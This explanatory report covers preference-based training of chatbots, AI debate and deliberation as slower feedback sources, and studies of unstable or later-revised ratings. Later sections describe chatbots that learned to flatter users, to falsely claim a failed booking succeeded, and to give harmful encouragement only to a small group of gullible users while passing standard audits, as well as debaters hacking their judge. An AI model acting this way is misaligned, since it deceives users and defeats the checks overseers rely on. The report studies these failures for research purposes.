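# Debate and structured deliberation as complements to online preference feedback

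## How immediate ratings, debate verdicts and deliberated judgements can train a model

Companies that offer AI chatbots train them partly on human judgements of their answers. Most of these judgements are quick, such as a user pressing thumbs up or a paid rater reading two answers and picking one. Online preference feedback means ratings and comparisons that developers collect while they train a model or while people use it, and then use for further training. Two slower methods are AI debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and structured deliberation, in which people discuss a question under set rules before they decide. Both cost more per judgement. The argument for using them anyway is that a person who has heard the objections to an answer may judge it differently from a person who has only read it.

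Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is miserable at work and wants to resign. The chatbot replies that she clearly knows her own mind and should hand in her notice this week. She feels relieved and clicks thumbs up. Her click is an immediate rating, a judgement someone makes as soon as they see an answer, without discussion, opposing arguments or knowledge of the consequences. Now suppose instead that another AI system criticises the answer in front of a judge, pointing out that she mentioned a mortgage, said nothing about savings, and will receive her annual bonus in two months. The chatbot defends its advice by arguing that her health is suffering. The judge reads the exchange and sides with the critic, and this decision is a debate verdict. Or suppose that six people read a short briefing on the case, discuss it for an hour with a moderator, and decide that the answer should have asked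 about money before recommending anything. Their decision is a deliberated judgement, which is any judgement people reach after reflection, discussion or hearing arguments on both sides.

None of these judgements settles whether she should resign. Hindsight feedback, such as a rating she gave six months later after living with the result, could contradict all of them. But each judgement can make the model more or less likely to give answers of this kind, and the training method is much the same whichever one a developer uses.

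### The training loop

That machinery is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. It starts from a language model that can already answer questions, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater says which is better. Some interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers often reduce the rating to a choice between A and B before training. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other one. If both answers tell the unhappy employee to resign, the rater's choice doesn't show whether the model should have asked about her savings.

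Developers then train another network, the reward model, to predict such choices. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score *r*, for a prompt and an answer together. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

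Suppose the reward model gives the "hand in your notice" answer a score of 2 and a more cautious answer a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the bolder answer is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the bolder answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the cautious one. The gradient on the score difference is nearly three times as large in the second case.

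The formula does not record how the rater reached the choice. A three-second comparison and a verdict after an hour's argument both enter as one chosen answer and one rejected answer. The formula also does not distinguish a population in which 73 people in 100 firmly prefer bold advice from one in which everybody wavers.

A thumbs-up concerns a single answer, so it needs slightly different treatment. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained classifiers to predict whether a user would give a reply a thumbs-up or a heart, or continue the conversation within ten minutes. These signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, so comparisons by trained annotators remained the main reward. Meta ended up using only the thumbs-up and continuation predictions, to help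 select training examples.

In the last step of the loop, the policy answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, give the standard objective, which amounts to maximising

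$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, and the KL term measures how far the new policy's answers have moved from those of a reference model, normally the one that training started from. The constant β sets the price of moving.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what raters want, and a policy optimised hard enough against it will produce answers that it scores too highly. This happened with Meta's twelfth version. The reward model scored its replies above those of the previous version on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, whereas successful versions had scored between 50% and 65%. In a week-long randomised test with real users, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and its breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues afterwards treated any win rate above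 65% as a warning. However, they measured success by engagement, which is roughly how many people use the characters and how much. A reply that kept an unhappy employee chatting all evening could therefore count as a success whether or not it was good advice.

### Fixed datasets and continual collection

A developer can run this loop once, on a fixed set of comparisons, or repeat it with new ones. Kim and colleagues call the fixed version offline preference learning. In the online version, the model from the previous round writes answers to new prompts, a person or another model picks between them, and the developer uses those choices to train the model in the next round. The data are then on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the current version of the model. Lambert notes that practitioners use "on-policy" a little loosely, for data from the current family of models, and that the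 need for such data is better known from practice than from published studies.

Meta's reward model became less accurate when it wasn't trained on new comparisons. A version that had seen comparisons up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices correctly 72.5% of the time on that month's batch, but only 55.8% to 57.5% of the time on the next three. On comparisons that annotators made during live chats, accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%, which is no better than chance. Adding each new batch restored accuracy. Old feedback therefore lost value, but the policy, the conversations and the product were all changing over these months, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from people wanting different things.

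People's preferences change, which is a problem for the theory as well as the practice. Reinforcement learning was developed in settings where the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) objects that human preferences "constantly drift temporally". *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this drift from dependence on context, using the example of a household assistant that fetches drinks. One day, Kate asks for Coke. The next day she is sleepy, the assistant brings Coke again, and she explains that she prefers tea when sleepy. Her preference is the same as before, but the assistant had not learned that it depends on whether she is sleepy. The day after, the assistant brings tea and she says that she now likes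 coffee, so this time her preference has drifted.

Liang and colleagues prove that feedback after the event is necessary when preferences drift. Over *T* requests with at most *K* changes of preference, an assistant that never hears about its mistakes can make a number of them proportional to *T*, because it can't tell when a preference has changed. An assistant that updates after the first error following each change makes on the order of *K* mistakes. With a thousand drinks and five changes, that is a handful of errors instead of possibly hundreds. The proof assumes that the correction reveals the right action. This is reasonable for drinks, since Kate knows at the first sip. Someone who resigns from a job may not know for a year whether that was the right choice, and can't go back to test the alternative. Quick, continual feedback is therefore much better suited to following tastes than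 to choices whose results arrive late.

The same limit applies to recent work on learning from ordinary conversations. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed a public log of over a million ChatGPT conversations. By their count, 26.5% of user messages retried an earlier request and included feedback, such as asking for more detail, while only 1.25% were praise. They had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer using the user's follow-up, then trained on the pair, with the rewrite as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. They discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, since some user feedback makes answers worse. They also summarised each user's history into a short "persona", so that the model could learn that one person likes statistics and another likes analogies.

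This recovers far more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down does. In a separate test on mathematics, in which simulated users pointed to the faulty step in a solution, the method raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. But Jin and colleagues trained on stored conversations, with the assistant's side regenerated by a different model, so they showed that the signal is usable but did not run a live loop. A follow-up message is also still an immediate reaction. If the unhappy employee writes "be more supportive", the rewrite will be more supportive, and the training pair will push the model to be more supportive.

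Collecting feedback continually can also magnify a small initial bias. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the model itself or a separate reward model picked the winning answers, and over successive rounds the mix of qualities in the answers moved steadily away from the mix in the original human data. The next version produces more of whatever the labeller slightly favours, and the labeller then sees and approves more of it. Deployed products have also had trouble with quick approval, most visibly when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

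### Debate, consultancy and structured deliberation

Debate began as an answer to a different worry, that some answers contain flaws too subtle for a person to spot unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with five rules:

1. Two AI agents see the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may be identical.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
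4. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. It follows one line of attack and defence rather than covering every consideration about beaches and February weather. If both debaters are strong, the outcome of that line is evidence about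 all the others.

In self-play training, the model argues against a copy of itself and the verdict supplies the reward. Because the debate is zero-sum, each copy has an incentive to expose the other's errors, including telling the judge what they want to hear. Both copies may open with the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, the model can give a user its opening answer without a debate, having learned to choose that answer in the expectation that an opponent would attack it.

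All this depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. Their early test used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs, one honest and one not, took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a weak classifier that could see nothing else. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. The honest program won 74.4% of games when its opponent could change its story and 88.9% when the opponent had to name its false digit in advance, which is why debaters state their answers before arguing. The programs could not fake pixels, however, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) leaves open whether the claim holds where statements are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are more persuasive than they are. In the resignation case, a judge can check what is said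 about the mortgage against the conversation, but the more persuasive debater may win on whether the woman would be happier elsewhere. Irving and colleagues also worried about belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already like its conclusion.

The judge's weaknesses matter because training adapts to them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a formal analysis of the game, treats the judge as part of the game's definition rather than as a player, so changing the judge changes the payoffs and therefore the winning strategies. If a confident tone sways the judge, sounding confident helps a debater win. In judge hacking, a policy learns to win approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of giving better answers. Meta's twelfth version exploited a reward model in much the same way.

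Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues unopposed for one answer, which may be wrong. Judges might do better after a debate merely because they have more to read, so the comparison helps to separate the value of opposition from the value of hearing any informed argument.

In structured deliberation, people discuss a question under rules that typically include a balanced briefing, moderation and a recorded decision. In the debate game, an agent that abandons its argument for a better one loses, which Irving and colleagues concede is unnatural in human discussion, where both sides learn from each other. The six people discussing the resignation can change their minds, combine two partly right views, or decide that the question needs rephrasing. They may produce a vote, a set of private ratings given after the discussion, or a page of reasons,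 and each is used differently in training.

### Where a slower judgement can enter the loop

The most direct way to use a debate judge's verdict or a group's deliberated choice is as a training label for the reward model, either alongside the quick comparisons or in place of them. Volume is a bigger problem than speed. Lambert describes vendors delivering human comparisons in weekly batches over a typical six-week contract, so a judgement that takes some days can fit, provided the model has not changed too much by the time it arrives. But even a small academic experiment by Kim and colleagues started with 10,000 comparisons and used 5,000 new prompts in each round. If six people spent an hour on each of 5,000 comparisons, each round would take 30,000 hours of work.

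A verdict can also serve as the reward itself, with no separate preference model in between. In the pure form of debate training, the judge decides each game and the policy is updated on that verdict, so every game needs a verdict before training can continue. Jin and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt in one of their methods. At that rate, 5,000 prompts would require 320,000 scores. No human panel can supply that many, as Irving and colleagues expected. They proposed training a model to predict human verdicts, letting it judge most debates, and measuring its reliability by showing some of the same debates to people. They argued that this model could be weaker than the debaters, on the assumption that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. The drawback is that training again depends on a learned approximation, which has errors of its own.

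Far fewer slow judgements are needed if quick labels still supply most of the training signal and the slow judgements are used to check them. A random sample of 400 answers is enough to estimate how often the two disagree to within about five percentage points, and a developer can use the result to correct labels, give some of them less weight, or hold back a release. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) illustrates why even a quick signal that looks excellent is worth checking. A reward model trained on users' "love" reactions predicted the live rate of those reactions across ten past model updates with a correlation of 0.95. Even so, the paper advises using it to approve changes only alongside separate tests of helpfulness, factuality and safety, because on its own it mostly rewards a positive tone.

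Meta's experience with repeated labelling also suggests that a limited supply of expensive judgements is more useful for testing models than for training them. When three annotators independently judged the same pairs, reward models trained on one randomly chosen label per pair did about as well as models trained only on unanimous pairs. But the choice of labels mattered in testing. Training appeared to improve accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% when measured against single labels, while the same model gained about four points against unanimous ones. The annotators did not deliberate, however, and because they were judging which reply was more engaging, Nie and colleagues caution that factual tasks may need stricter labels in training as well.

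Finally, a slow judgement can become a written rule. The six people might agree that when someone proposes a step that is hard to reverse, the model should ask about money and dependants before it recommends anything. Paid raters or a grading model can then apply the rule to any number of answers at ordinary speed. The discussion may take weeks, but it only has to happen once. Meta did something similar on a modest scale when it noticed that version twelve was overusing emojis. It changed the guidelines for annotators and the mix of training data, and the next versions used fewer. However, a rule loses the detail of the cases that prompted it, and graders may apply it where the group would not have. Revising it often can also make older and newer labels contradict each other. Nie and colleagues deliberately kept their annotation guidelines almost unchanged, and they say this is why they could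 train a single reward model on labels from different months.

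## What repeated and delayed ratings show about first reactions

The training loop treats a click as a report of the rater's preference. If so, a person who sees the same answer again next week should give it roughly the same rating, unless something relevant has happened since. Developers can seldom check this because they rarely ask the same person to rate the same answer twice. In the few studies that have checked, ratings often changed, for reasons ranging from inattention to the discovery that an answer was false.

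### Ratings without a settled preference behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times, and found that on several issues the earlier answers barely predicted the later ones. Many respondents seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that feedback on AI models contains them too. One annotator in their data saw the same exchange three times, in which a user typed "Hello" and the model offered to help. The annotator rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, scores that are hard to explain by any preference about greetings.

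A person with a constructed preference has relevant considerations in mind but no ready-made judgement. The psychologist Paul Slovic described in 1995 how people assemble a judgement on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They may choose A over B, then give B the higher score when they rate each separately. Another annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal reply to the question of whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem fair-minded or evasive, and perhaps the annotator noticed a different side each time. Ratings like these carry some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks answer A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, which a reward model can reasonably learn. Ratings become a problem when they depend on something irrelevant, such as which answer came first.

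Raters with firm preferences can also mean different things by the same word. When asked which reply to the unhappy employee is more "helpful", one rater may look for information about notice periods, another for sympathy, and a third for something she could do tomorrow. All three might give the same ratings a month later, so asking twice would not reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they read the instructions, and testing statistically whether different groups respond differently to the same item. Rewriting the instructions would probably help more here than a debate about the reply.

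### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two public datasets that contain repeated or very similar items. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find items with similar meanings, then counted how often one person's scores for a similar pair differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

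Both percentages are imperfect measures of inconsistency. In a robustness check on PRISM at the same similarity threshold, the rate was 54.9% across 43,933 pairs, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain why this differs from their other PRISM figure. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those the researchers considered one request worse than the other. An annotator who scored the worse request well above the milder one was not being inconsistent. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, such cases account for about 106 of the 240 differences.

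The remaining three pairs ask for the same thing in different words, so they are a fairer test. Annotators' two scores were within 15 points 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

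Averaging over many annotators removes some of this variation, but not all. For two questions about reverse-engineering software, 22.2% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences cancelled out, and the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3. The two reactor requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7, and a larger panel would not close that gap because the wording shifted people's ratings in the same direction. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and someone could reasonably find ignored alarms more sinister than a suppressed shutdown.

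For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were identical but one person's scores differed by 15 to 90 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and 4 as mistakes, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's question. Only one looked like a real but unsettled view about values. In that case, the model agreed with a user that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, and an annotator scored the reply at 63 and 85. The researchers suggest that deliberation might help settle a view like that, but for greetings they would drop the ratings instead.

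The sample contains only ratings that changed, so these proportions don't estimate how common each problem is. The researchers also relied on their own opinion of whether anybody could have a preference about the content when they sorted the ratings, so it is unsurprising that they classed every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude. Some annotators may have had a good reason to score the same words differently, because the researchers matched the prompt and reply but not the conversation before them.

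The paper's most striking result uses another measure, which covers far more of PluriHarms. Three language models sorted the requests into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator *a* and theme *t* with at least five ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_a^{\mathrm{rand}}(t)\right]}$$

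The ratio divides the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a small random sample of that annotator's ratings. A ratio of 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict the score, and most annotators averaged below 1. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.19 points more harmful than the less consistent half. When the researchers filtered out annotators with high ratios, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests.

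The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, though Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as a shift caused by filtering. If the halves are the same size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The flips come from simulations that drew five annotators per request and treated a score of 50 as the line between harmful and harmless. With so few votes, requests near 50 flip easily. The appendix reports 17 flips when only the more consistent annotators vote and 11 when only the less consistent ones do, but does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

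Filtering also doesn't prove that the discarded ratings were meaningless, because the ratio never compares two ratings of the same item. Suppose an annotator scores five requests about self-harm at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, because they range from a plea for safety advice to a demand for encouragement. If she spreads her scores just as widely elsewhere, her ratio will be about 1, as though she were rating at random. A colleague who gives all five a 90 because the topic is self-harm will have a ratio of zero, so the filter will keep him and drop her. Some of the 13-point gap could therefore reflect a stricter outlook rather than more genuine preferences. Age, politics, education and other personal characteristics explained very little of the variation in the ratio, so the filter doesn't simply remove one demographic group. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the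 filtered ratings would be any better.

One proposal for a more direct test is to slip repeated items into annotators' ordinary work, each at least 20 items after the original. This would be fairly cheap. In the proposal's example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The results would show a developer which ratings are unstable, but not which of two conflicting ratings to believe.

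### Ratings given again two days later

A second rating is more interesting when the person has learned something since the first. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to collect such ratings. Eight volunteers used a browser extension for two weeks. When they talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine practical topics, such as travel, shopping or job applications, a pop-up prompted them to rate the exchange on five-point scales. If they later opened an email, such as a booking confirmation, that was on the same topic and shared enough words with the conversation, the extension displayed the old exchange and the scales again. The volunteers had 182 such conversations, most about homework, and rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

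| Dimension | Ratings that changed | Went up | Went down | Mean change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

People's ratings were less favourable the second time on every dimension, including harmfulness, where a higher score is worse. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and one p-value of 0.045 among five tests is weak evidence. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, which would be almost impossible by chance if the changes were independent. The p-value of 0.068 for clarity therefore suggests that the test compared each participant's averages and that a few people made most of the changes.

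The interviews are more informative than the average ratings. One participant, an estate agent, had relied on ChatGPT when she told colleagues about a workplace policy with complete confidence. She lowered her rating after a colleague explained that the policy was no longer in force. A teaching assistant raised his scores for relevance and accuracy after consulting several research papers. A third participant said that the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the chatbot affirmed her. In her case, the questioning itself seems to have changed her judgement, apart from anything she learned from events.

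The cause of the downward drift is therefore uncertain. An email about hotels doesn't show that the user acted on the chatbot's advice, and the study had no comparison group of users who were asked again without such an email. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish better judgement from changed expectations or from hindsight bias, the tendency to feel afterwards that one could have seen the outcome coming. Two weeks is also too short to study most of the decisions that people regret. The study does establish that some immediate ratings rest on beliefs that users will correct within days.

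### How the interface and the question change the answer

In everyday use, a person's goals, knowledge and way of seeing the question may change between two ratings. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, separated these influences by giving every participant the same goal. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle on a grid loses a point for each move, gains a point for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. Suppose one three-move path collects a coin but leads away from the destination, and another three-move path heads straight for it. The first has scored −2 so far and the second −3. Someone who judges by points will prefer the first path, and someone who judges by the quality of the driving will prefer the second, although both want the vehicle to finish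 with as many points as possible.

In one experiment with about 40 people per group, one group saw each path's points so far, another saw how far its moves fell short of the best play, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told participants to use these numbers, but the preferences of those who saw one still moved towards it. Teaching people, in groups of ten, to judge by one of the two measures also shifted their preferences towards it. When participants switched to a new game with a spaceship, those who had learned to judge by points continued to do so, but training in the other method had no detectable effect, perhaps because it had tired them out. Changing only the wording of the question had a less reliable effect, which was significant for some methods and settings but not others.

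More uniform answers did not always make better training data. The people who had learned to judge by points followed that rule more closely than the control group did, but the reward functions trained on their choices performed comparatively poorly.

Because the researchers fixed the goal and randomly assigned the screens, they could show that presentation alone changes what people say they prefer, although paths on a grid are much simpler than advice about a job. A debate transcript or a moderator's briefing also presents some considerations and omits others. If judges change their minds after reading one, they may have understood the question better, or they may have adopted the standard it emphasized most.

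### Whether the later judgement should count for more

The usual argument for trusting a considered judgement over a first reaction is that the person has had time to notice more. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn this into a formal condition called reflective endorsement. They write *τ* for the whole course of a person's dealings with an AI system and *θ_T* for the person's preferences at the end, time *T*. The system's behaviour is acceptable only if

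$$D_{\mathrm{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \leq \varepsilon$$

where *D* measures how strongly the person, looking back, would have preferred an alternative that was readily available, and ε is the amount of regret that the designers will tolerate. The condition guards against advice that feels good for an evening. It also protects advice that feels bad for an evening. If a chatbot tells the unhappy employee to work out her savings before she resigns, it might get a thumbs-down tonight and her thanks in the spring.

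Whether the employee endorses the decision then depends on *T*. They might regret resigning after a month without pay, be glad of it after a year and regret it again after five. Kanwal and Tran accept that endorsement is relative to the date and mention requiring it over a longer period instead, but someone still has to choose that period.

A deeper objection is that reflection also constructs preferences. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or price them. They also describe studies in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had been unsure beforehand. An employee who resigned after being advised to may approve of the advice partly because she took it. Her approval a year later would then be partly an effect of the advice, and so a poor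 independent check on whether the advice was good.

The AI system may also be one of the influences on her. A system that learns to win later approval could do so by giving good advice, or by slowly changing what the user wants. Kanwal and Tran therefore limit how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline such as very little intervention or, in education, a human tutor. Choosing the baseline is again a value judgement. They also discuss a stricter criterion from Carroll and colleagues, which permits only behaviour that is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every preference the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran point out that this would often lead the system to do nothing.

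A later judgement is not always wiser than an earlier one. People often plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are far off, then take the smaller one when it comes within reach. Similarly, a student might ask a chatbot on Sunday for a strict revision timetable and resent it by Wednesday evening. If training always favours the later rating, the model will learn to write lenient timetables, even though the student thought more clearly about the exam on Sunday. Hunger, stress and tiredness can distort a second judgement as easily as a first one. When a person made a judgement therefore matters less than what they knew, how much time they had and what pressure they were under.

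Factual errors are much easier to deal with. The estate agent's second rating was better than her first because the policy was no longer in force when ChatGPT described it, which anybody could have checked. There is no need to decide whether her earlier or later judgment has more authority. Kanwal and Tran make a similar distinction. They require that a system not increase, on average, the factual errors on which people's preferences rest, but they explicitly do not extend this rule to moral disagreement. Facts can still change what people want. In their earlier research, students who held mistaken folk theories changed their educational preferences once they had better information.

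Even with facts, it matters whether the information was available when the model answered. If a hotel doubles its prices the day after a chatbot recommends it, the traveller may mark down an answer that was right at the time, and training on that rating would penalise the model for bad luck. Ratings based on simulated consequences carry the same risk and also depend on how realistic the simulation is.

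For matters of taste, the latest rating is usually the best guide, but only because it is the most recent. If Kate switches from tea to coffee, her taste has changed, but her earlier preference for tea wasn't a mistake. Asking again can show whether a taste is stable, but a long discussion is unlikely to add much.

Ratings that depend on values are harder to interpret, because two people can reflect equally carefully on whether a chatbot should agree with a political opinion and still disagree. One person can also change her mind without having been wrong before. Overwriting her first rating with the second treats the change as a correction, so it would be better to keep both ratings and her reason for the change, which reflective interviews can collect. If the employee says she had forgotten about her bonus, her first rating contained an error that the developer can fix. If she says security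 now matters more to her, her values have changed, and her first rating may still accurately record what she wanted then.

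## What happens when models are trained on immediate or on later feedback

The estate agent who trusted ChatGPT about a lapsed policy corrected her rating within days. If a developer had trained on her first rating before she corrected it, the model would have become slightly more likely to give other users confident, outdated answers.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

A much larger mistake of this kind reached the public in April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI explained it in a short report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means flattering people or agreeing with them when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

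OpenAI's staff usually test many small training changes separately, then combine the promising ones into a single update. During reinforcement learning, the model's score comes from several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

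OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A signal can lose influence in this way even if nobody alters it. For example, the primary signal might score a cautious reply to the unhappy employee one point above a flattering reply, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.8 points higher. If only the primary signal counts, training favours the cautious reply. If the primary signal has 40% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 60%, the cautious reply gains 0.4 points and loses 0.48, so training favours the flattering reply. These numbers are invented, as neither report gives the real weights.

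Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. The update had added those clicks to training, so the test partly measured success with the same signal, and a model that had learned to collect thumbs-ups would be expected to pass. Some expert testers, who spend far longer with each model, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company launched the update because users had responded well, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

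The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some models early, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results looked good. In the shorter report, OpenAI also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily, but did not explain how it would measure this.

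The reports don't establish whether the thumbs signal caused the problem. To separate the effects of the three changes, OpenAI would have had to train eight versions, one for each combination, and it reported no such comparison. It called its explanation an early assessment. The episode also doesn't show how far to trust the testers. They were right this time, but OpenAI does not say how often similar misgivings about other updates had proved groundless.

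*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports a cleaner test of one factor, the weight given to predicted "love" reactions. Users were randomly assigned to three versions of a chatbot that differed in this weight. The moderate version received 9.7% more of these reactions than the baseline and the aggressive version 28% more. But the aggressive version began ending conversations unnecessarily. Giving the reaction more weight therefore produced more of it, although that doesn't show that users got better help.

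### Training on the approval of simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to play the users, because researchers can't ethically let a chatbot practise manipulating vulnerable people. Their chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. After each round of conversations, they trained it on the simulated ratings using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which works with single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings instead of comparisons. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, so the feedback was on-policy.

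Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one task, users wanted to book a trip but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. They tended to mark the chatbot down for admitting the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

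Most real people would presumably not reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users who did and did not reward it. Even when only 2% did, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and give them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or dependent, but the result also held without the hint.

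An average rating would never reveal this, and a small audit might not either. If a group makes up 2% of users, a developer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from that group. A sample of 400 would contain about eight, but reviewers would still have to notice what was wrong with them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

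The remedies Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding conventional safety data, up to three-quarters of the training mix, improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful therapy advice. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, this filter stopped the chatbot from lying but not from discouraging users from booking, which was harder to detect. In any training scheme, a second judge can remove only the faults it recognises.

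These experiments show what training can do when ratings are exploitable, but not how common such ratings are. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harm, and they acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They cite, as evidence from real people, a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions.

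### How much of the flattery comes from raters

Later research has looked for the bias in real preference data. Because a model should agree with a user who is right, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. In three public datasets, they counted how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival and how often it was less agreeable. The first figure was higher by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers acted as users, by 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, and by only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

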